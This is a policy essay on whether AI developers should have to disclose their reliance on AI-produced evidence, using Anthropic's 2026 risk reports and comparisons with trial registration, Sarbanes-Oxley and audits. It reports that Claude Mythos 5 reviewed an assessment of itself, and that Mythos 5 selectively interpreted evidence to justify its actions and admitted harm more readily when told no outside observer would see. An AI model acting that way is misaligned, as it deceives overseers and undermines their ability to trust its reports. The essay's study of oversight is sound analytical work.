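Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, when the filters had been off on the feedback platforms for about nine months. The August report says that Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in the February report. The company therefore revised its February rating from very low to low.

That revision shows how a dated record helps keep a developer accountable. Because Anthropic had put "very low" in writing, readers can see both the error and its cause.

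The same history counts against the idea that writing a disclosure makes a company discover its own problems. To write the February report, Anthropic had to describe the risk from biological weapons and its defences against that risk, yet the gap stayed open for about two more months. Staff can only check the places they think of, and a form with fixed fields would not have listed feedback platforms either. Staff in February and the agent in July both left part of the evidence unreviewed.

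### Claude's review of the risk report

The August report also contains AI-produced evidence about itself. In Section 2.20, about two pages long, Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment in high-stakes settings.

Constantin reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Staff asked it whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew, omitted anything important or redacted too much. The model took 24 minutes. It had far more access than the independent human reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR, who had only the internal version of the report when they reviewed the same section.

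The review begins by declaring a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." The report deals with "models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2" in a separate section, so the main assessment evidently covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use. Mythos 5 was in effect reviewing an argument that it is itself unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is a closer conflict than the one it declared.

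The review calls the assessment candid and largely faithful, then makes three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- The assessment relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted a whole incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, although it could have published an abstract description.

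It also revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating from very low to low. Anthropic replied that the criticisms were fair and that addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile with more time, but it published the report without doing so.

### How much weight the review deserves

A reader should treat the criticisms and the praise differently. Staff can check the criticisms, for example by finding out whether the data mechanism really failed. They evidently judged all three fair, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to agree to false complaints about its own report. The claim that the report is "largely faithful" is much harder to check, because it depends on what the model read, what it overlooked and whether it would have reported everything it found.

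The 24 minutes alone are weak evidence about this, since an AI system can read far faster than a person. It would be more useful to know how many documents the model opened and how it chose them. Better still, Anthropic could test the model by inserting five deliberate misstatements into a draft, asking for a review and counting how many it catches.

Twenty-six days after the risk report came out, Anthropic's assessment of the break-ins found that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what it was doing, and that it appeared to be worse in this respect than the company's newer models. When staff asked the model about possible harm from its actions during the incident, it was more likely to admit harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Both findings are relevant to how far to trust Mythos 5's judgment of its own maker's report, but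 nobody who read the report in August could have taken them into account. Neither finding shows that the review was biased. A hacking exercise is very different from a document review, and the review did include unwelcome criticisms.

Mowshowitz questions the report's confidence that training has not distorted the tests of alignment, because a company that knows what it will measure tends to optimise for it. He notes that Claude's review raises the same concern. His agreement is reassuring about the review, but he had read it, so he did not reach the point independently.

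The criticisms arrived while Anthropic could still change the draft, which is when supporters of disclosure expect scrutiny to have an effect. The company published the criticisms but did not fully act on them. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that the report several times concedes an objection and then keeps its conclusion.

The review therefore makes it easier to hold Anthropic to account if the data mechanism causes serious trouble, because the company can't claim that nobody had pointed out the mechanism's failures. The case gives much less support to the idea that disclosure changes decisions. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in the same report, but it attributed this to the recent break-ins and said that its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

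### The three cases as entries under the example duty

Filling in the four fields from what Anthropic published produces uneven results.

| Field of the example duty | Transcript search | Contractor conversations | Review of the risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions that rested on AI-produced evidence | That three break-ins had occurred, later four | That the missing filters very probably did not raise real-world risk | None clearly did |
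| The model that produced the evidence | An unnamed agent, then "Claude" | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment |
| How much humans checked, and the result | No figure in the company's summary | 92 of 1,197 flagged transcripts, with no clear misuse | Staff agreed with the criticisms, with no reported check of the praise |
| The decision without the evidence | Probably a slower disclosure | Not stated | Probably the same |

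The contractor disclosure is again the most informative, because only its field for human checks contains a number. The calculations above depend on that number. The fourth field is mostly guesswork, even for a company that published 186 pages.

The example duty would not have required any of these entries, because Anthropic used the AI-produced evidence to decide what to tell the public, not whether to train, use or release a model. SiliconANGLE reported that staff were already using Model 2 heavily when the risk report came out, so a review of that report could not have informed the decision to start using it. To cover cases like these, legislators would have to extend the duty to a developer's public statements about safety.

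### Reliance that nobody disclosed

All three cases come from one company. Constantin wrote in mid-August that no rival, which would include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The closest parallel is OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, which was also a voluntary account of an embarrassing failure. But it was about what the company's models had done, not how far the company had trusted an AI system's judgment about them.

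The known cases all come from Anthropic, possibly because other developers use AI reviewers less, check them better, discover fewer of their mistakes or publish less about them. Outsiders can't tell which, so the cases don't show that Anthropic relies on AI judgment more than its competitors do.

A case becomes public only if the developer discovers it and decides to publish it. Suppose AI reviews at all frontier developers left 20 serious gaps in a year, and the companies discovered six and published three. Or suppose the reviews left only four gaps, and the companies discovered three and published them all. The public would see three cases either way, although the first scenario has five times as many gaps.

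Discovery also depends partly on luck. If Anthropic had not been preparing transcripts for METR, it might still believe there were three break-ins, and nobody would count the July search as a failure. A developer that never invites an outside reviewer has fewer chances to find such gaps, so its record may show fewer failures.

The second step, the choice to publish, could make the disclosed cases look better or worse than is typical. A company might release its better cases, where staff had read every important transcript, and not disclose reviews that nobody checked. Or the public might mostly see the bad cases, because failures attract more attention than accurate AI reviews. Three examples therefore can't show how often developers rely on AI judgment prematurely.

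At least one piece of relevant evidence is missing: the incident that Anthropic redacted and that Claude, in its review, considered so informative. Mowshowitz judged the report a moderately positive sign about the company, but only assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst. His reaction gives developers some reason to be candid, since an expert critic trusted Anthropic slightly more after reading about its mistakes. A company with much worse mistakes might not expect the same response.

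Outside reviewers can at least tell readers that something is missing. In its high-access work in the autumn, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic says that since 29 April 2026 its policy has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, to request an external review of a risk report. The Trust had not done so for the August report. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy requires an independent review only when a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic itself considers the report significantly redacted.

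Voluntary disclosures are also poor evidence about what a mandate would do. Anthropic had already chosen to publish regular risk reports, so a legal duty might add only a few missing figures. The duty would most affect developers that now publish nothing about their AI reviewers, and no one outside those companies knows what they would disclose.

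## How timing, verification and penalties change the result

A mandate would reach developers that now publish nothing about their AI reviewers, but its effect would depend on how legislators wrote it. They would have to decide when a developer files its entry, who signs it, who checks it, and what happens if it is late, false or alarming. Regulators of medical research and company accounts have already tried most of the options.

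### Filing before the results are in

A developer that writes its entry at release already knows how its tests came out, so it can choose which checks to report. In the chemistry test, an AI grader marked 9,600 answers as refusals. Suppose 120 of them contain useful help. If chemists read 50 at random, there is a 53% chance that they find no errors. If they read three separate samples of 50 and the developer reports only the one with the fewest errors, the chance that it can report no errors rises to 90%. The developer could then truthfully say "our chemists checked 50 random refusals and found no errors", but the statement would be almost worthless as evidence that the grader was accurate.

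Medical researchers face the same temptation. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other things, and one of them may well improve by chance. Trial registration is meant to stop researchers from picking that one afterwards. They declare beforehand, in a public registry, which result will decide whether the treatment worked. This is called the primary outcome.

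Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by one American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when nobody registered trials in advance, 17 found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all registered before publication, only 2 did, but 12 found a significant benefit on another measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome at the end, almost half of the later trials could have claimed success.

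Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. They found that the later trials compared drugs with placebos about as often as the earlier ones, which rules out a shift away from placebo comparisons as the explanation. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, making it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Of the 25 later trials, 18 first received funding before 2000, so many of them probably registered partway through.

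Researchers can also register a plan and then ignore it. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (*COMPare*, 2019). In 58 of them, the researchers reported results that departed from the registered plan without declaring the change, although all five journals had endorsed a guideline that requires such declarations. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Checking a single trial took one to seven hours, which helps explain why few readers do it.

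In psychology, filing a plan made less difference to results than its supporters had hoped. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 studies with filed plans to 193 similar studies without them, and found no robust difference in how often they reported positive results. The studies with plans did have larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size needed. Reviewing the plans may have a larger effect. In an earlier study that van den Akker and colleagues cite, 44% of results were positive when reviewers had approved the plan before researchers collected data, compared with 96% in ordinary papers, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

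A developer could file a similar plan before it starts testing. The plan would name the AI grader and state how many passed answers staff will read, how staff will choose those answers, and what error rate would lead the company to limit or postpone the release. Staff would then know what they would have to explain before they had a result to defend, which is when accountability is most likely to improve their thinking.

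The main drawback of requiring a plan is reduced flexibility. A new model may behave in ways that staff did not anticipate when they wrote the plan, so they need to be able to change it, provided they record the change and the reason. Developers also make many small decisions about training and internal use. If each decision needed its own plan, staff would soon copy the previous plan instead of writing a new one.

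### Deadlines without fines

Since 2017, a federal rule has specified which clinical trials must submit results to the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting their main data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a trial's sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted 41% of them on time and 64% at all. The FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by then, but the researchers found no sign that it had imposed any.

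The FDA said it preferred voluntary compliance. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, it later rejected a petition to fine sponsors but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings. In March 2026 the agency contacted more than 2,200 sponsors and investigators. Wicks and Clissold (2026) report in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* that, by the FDA's analysis, about 30% of the trials probably covered by the reporting requirement still had no results in the registry. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists eight formal notices of noncompliance and no fines.

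Sponsors of newly approved drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions behaved very differently. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied the trials behind these drugs in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*. Sponsors had reported results in the registry for only 10 of the 101 trials that predated the reporting law, but for all 41 of the trials that it covered. For 32 of those 41, the results arrived within 30 days of the drug's approval. The sample is small, but the companies probably reported because they wanted the FDA's approval and its staff were already examining their trials.

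Legislators could use the same incentive by barring a developer from releasing a model until a state agency confirms it has received a complete entry. An official would only have to check that each field contained an answer. A missing entry would hold up the release automatically, whereas under SB 53 the attorney general has to sue. But this condition would not ensure that the answers were true, and it would be hard to apply to training and internal use, which the agency can't see. A slow agency could also delay a release needlessly.

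Frontier developers would probably meet deadlines more often than the typical trial sponsor. DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors with the most registered trials had almost 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers, blame most failures on missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible, rather than a wish to hide bad results. If they are right, naming one responsible person would help.

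### A named officer

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify that its financial reports are not materially misleading. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. Internal controls are procedures that prevent errors and theft, such as requiring two signatures for a large payment. Management must also report every year on whether the controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion too.

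The act did not tell companies which controls to adopt. In *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (2025), the Harvard law professor and former SEC general counsel told Congress that even a large company may keep weak controls as long as it discloses them. Many companies do so. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, describes research on 733 companies that disclosed a serious weakness. After a year, 59% had fixed it, but after three years 30% were still reporting the same weakness. Disclosure probably prompted many of the fixes, though some companies would have made them anyway.

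Only 32% of the companies that later had to make a material correction to their accounts had reported a serious weakness beforehand. Those that had reported one were then more likely than the others to face lawsuits and SEC sanctions, and to lose managers. Managers who had reported nothing could plausibly say that they had not known of any weakness.

An officer at an AI developer who never asked about the grader could make the same excuse, so the certificate should state what the officer did to find out, for example "I have seen the log of human checks for every conclusion listed here." The law should also specify who must sign, because a company left to choose might pick a junior compliance manager who has no power to delay anything. Sarbanes-Oxley names the two top posts, and the equivalent here would be the person who approves the release.

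Experts still disagree about whether Sarbanes-Oxley improved company accounts overall. Corrections to published accounts rose at first, as audits became stricter, and then fell. Coates attributes the fall to better controls. Cunningham (2025), in a statement for the same congressional hearing, objects that corrections later surged again and argues that companies may design controls for "auditability rather than effectiveness". Coates and Srinivasan concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that research could not establish whether the act caused the improvement or whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

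Some costs are easier to measure. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that the median rise in audit fees was $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company first needed an auditor's opinion on its controls. That figure excludes the company's own staff time, and the sample may not be typical. Allen (2025) presented evidence that the requirement may also harm innovation at young firms. A frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue could easily afford such a fee. The loss of candour might matter more, because an officer who is personally at risk will ask lawyers to review the entry, and they may well replace it with boilerplate.

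### Independent audits

An honest officer can still sign a false entry if the logs are wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to see training processes and records of decisions, interview staff, and check the company's practices as well as its claims.

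How much such an audit would prove depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The level they recommend as a minimum for all frontier developers matches the best current practice. At that level, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. For now, auditing would make a false entry riskier but not impossible.

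Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. CSIS reports that New York's bill originally had a similar requirement, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. A Michigan bill has one too, but is not close to becoming law. When the Illinois audits start in 2028, an auditor could find that a company had kept its published promises even if the auditor never examined the company's AI graders, because the state's rules don't specifically cover them. The example duty would give the auditor four specific statements to check.

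Financial audits offer only weak evidence that outside verification would help. GAO examined 100 companies that had corrected their accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of those exempt from the auditor's opinion on controls, 73% cited ineffective controls, compared with 59% of the others. But exempt companies are also smaller, and a gap of this size could be due to chance.

Readers also need to know how far to trust the auditor. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* that every audit report state who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 0 to 2 on each item. Developers and outside groups had published these reports between 2023 and early 2025. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but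 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic do better because they describe the reviewers' access.

An audit can go out of date within weeks. The yearly audit in Illinois could be several models behind. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, and want a new review after a major release or serious incident. Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that pay them, so Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to supervise them, like the one Sarbanes-Oxley created for accountants. By 2014 the accounting body had more than 600 staff and a budget of $180 million a year.

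### Auditors who use the same AI systems

Auditors would have as much text to examine as developers do, so they would use AI systems too. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible. Auditors could then rely on AI judgment prematurely, which is the problem the audit is supposed to catch.

Suppose an auditor has an AI model regrade all 9,600 answers that the developer's grader marked as refusals, 120 of which contain useful help. A model unrelated to the developer's grader might catch 70% of the 120 and miss 36. A closely related model might catch only 10% and miss 108, and the same model the developer used might catch almost none. In each case the auditor could truthfully report having re-examined every answer.

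For a test like this one, the auditor doesn't need AI, because chemists can read a random sample. The objection is much more serious for searches as large as Anthropic's. For those, the auditor could plant its own secret set of bad transcripts, which the developer could not tune its search to find. Auditors should also fill in the four fields about their own work, so that readers know which model the auditor used and how much of the model's output a person checked.

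### Comply or explain

A comply-or-explain rule sets a standard but lets a company depart from it if it gives a reason. For example, the standard might be that staff read at least 300 randomly chosen results that the developer's AI system passed. Under the example duty, zero is an acceptable answer, but under this rule a developer that checked nothing would have to explain why.

Companies' explanations for not following a rule may not be informative. Coates and Srinivasan cite a study of a Dutch rule similar to the American certificate for officers. Companies that followed the rule made fewer of the unusual accounting adjustments that can be a sign of manipulation. Among companies that did not follow it, those that gave fuller explanations made no fewer of these adjustments than the rest. An AI developer could likewise write only that its grader is "state of the art".

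A standard can also lead developers to check less than they otherwise would. A developer that would have read 480 answers may stop at 300 if that is enough to meet the legal standard.

### Re-checking when reliance is high

If a developer's reliance on AI-produced evidence exceeded a set level, a stricter rule would require people to re-check some of that evidence before the developer could go ahead, even if the developer had explained its reliance.

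An outsider has to be able to verify the level. A rule that applies whenever "the decision depended on AI-produced evidence" would let the company decide whether it applied. A better version would apply when an AI system alone has cleared more than 90% of the results and people have read fewer than 300 of those. In the chemistry test, the grader alone cleared 96% of the answers and nobody read any of them, so chemists would have to read 300, which would take 15 hours at three minutes each.

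If 120 of the 9,600 answers are dangerous, the chemists have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only about 10 are dangerous, the chance falls to roughly 26%. The rule would therefore expose a poor grader but often miss rare errors, which planted examples are better at detecting. The rule must also set a consequence for finding a dangerous answer, such as requiring the company to read 1,000 more answers or to restrict the release until it has replaced the grader.

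Companies have a strong incentive to stay just below any threshold that triggers a requirement. Coates and Srinivasan cite evidence that some firms kept their market value under $75 million, the level at which they would have needed an auditor's opinion on their controls. Similarly, an AI developer could have staff glance at just enough answers to bring the grader's share below 90%. The rule might also waste the time of a company whose grader is excellent. Legislators could exempt developers that had recently measured the grader's error rate on the same kind of test and found it low, which would give companies a reason to measure it.

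### Where disclosure ends

A rule is still a disclosure rule if a company can do exactly what it planned and comply by describing it truthfully. The table applies this test to a developer that checked none of its AI-produced evidence.

| Rule | Could the developer comply and go ahead? | What the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Statement at release | Yes | A public record |
| Plan filed beforehand | Yes, if it planned no checks | Less freedom to choose checks after seeing results |
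| Officer's certificate | Yes | One person who has to ask |
| Audit of the statement | Yes, because the auditor would confirm the zero | A higher risk in lying |
| Comply or explain | Yes, with a reason | A standard to compare with |
| Re-checking above a set level | No | The check itself |

An auditor who only confirms that the company's figures are correct is enforcing disclosure, but one who decides whether the checks were good enough is applying a safety standard. If a company needs that second auditor's approval to release a model, the system amounts to licensing.

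There is a good argument that standards of this kind produce most of the benefit, even in the cases that supporters of disclosure cite. Water suppliers had to tell customers about breaches of limits that the law already set. Mine owners had to publish citations for breaking existing safety rules. American public companies had been legally required to keep reasonable financial controls since 1977, long before Sarbanes-Oxley made them report on those controls. In each case, disclosure drew attention to an existing standard. The example duty has no such standard behind it, so a critic can call a reported zero careless but not illegal. A company can also still decide that a long delay would cost more than the likely penalty, a choice that a binding re-check would remove.

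Disclosure can have some effect on its own. Power plants reduced their emission rates after they had to report greenhouse gases, even though no federal limit on carbon dioxide from existing plants was in force. Coates also points out that disclosure usually costs less than direct commands and makes lawmakers less likely to overreact after a scandal.

Legislators also don't yet know what to require. Nobody has established an acceptable error rate for AI graders, and the right rate for a chemical weapons test will not suit a test of whether a model flatters its users. The 90% and 300 in the re-checking rule are guesses, and a few years of comparable disclosures would let lawmakers set better figures. Even then, the rule would still need disclosure, because it would rely on the developer's own count of human checks.

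### One developer, a week from release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Friday. The AI grader has cleared 9,600 chemistry answers, but 120 of them contain useful help that nobody has noticed yet. The company's actions in the week before release depend on which version of the example duty applies.

If the company only has to publish its entry at release, an employee probably starts drafting it this week and discovers that nobody has read any of the 9,600 answers. A careful company has two chemists read 480 of them, and by Wednesday they find about six dangerous ones. It can then limit the release to vetted customers or publish the figure. A company in more of a hurry reads 50 answers and hopes to find no dangerous ones, or takes several small samples and reports the one with the fewest. It could also leave the drafting until Friday morning and publish a zero.

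In the second version, the company had to file a plan before the test began, signed by the executive who approves releases. In it, the company promised to have its chemists read a random sample of 480 and to limit the release if they found more than two errors. So the chemists have already read the sample and very probably found more than two. The executive can limit the release or sign a statement that the company is departing from its plan. Both are legal, but few executives would want a prosecutor to find that statement after an accident.

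The company now has more to gain from gaming the plan than from gaming the result. It could try the grader privately on an unfinished version of the model, learn that it misses problems in about 1% of the answers it clears, and then file a plan that tolerates 3%. Or it could file a strict plan for one minor test and base the release decision on other tests.

| What the company does | Chance of an acceptable result |
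|---|---|
| Reads 50 answers and hopes to find no errors | 53% |
| Reads three samples of 50 and reports the cleanest | 90% |
| Reads 480 under a plan that allows two errors | 6% |
| Reads 480 under a plan that allows 14 errors, or about 3% | Over 99% |

In the third version, an auditor also examines the plan and the checks. The auditor can ask why the company tolerates 3% and whether it ran earlier tests. During the final week, the auditor can reread part of the sample and check the logs to see whether chemists spent three minutes or ten seconds on each answer. The auditor can also compare the answers the grader saw then with a full list of the tests, which would have exposed the gap in Anthropic's July search. The auditor would probably catch a company that had read 50 answers and claimed 480.

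An auditor could do little more in a week. METR published its fastest review of Anthropic in 2026 after 29 days, so the auditor would have to start when the company files its plan. The company might respond by choosing a lenient auditor, or by hiring one only to confirm that staff read 480 answers, not to judge whether 480 was enough. Its safety team might also spend the week tidying logs instead of testing the model.

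Under all three versions, a company that planned no human checks could say so and release the model on Friday. With the re-checking rule added, its chemists would first have to spend 15 hours reading, and they would almost certainly find a dangerous answer. The Friday release would then depend on what the rule required after such a finding.
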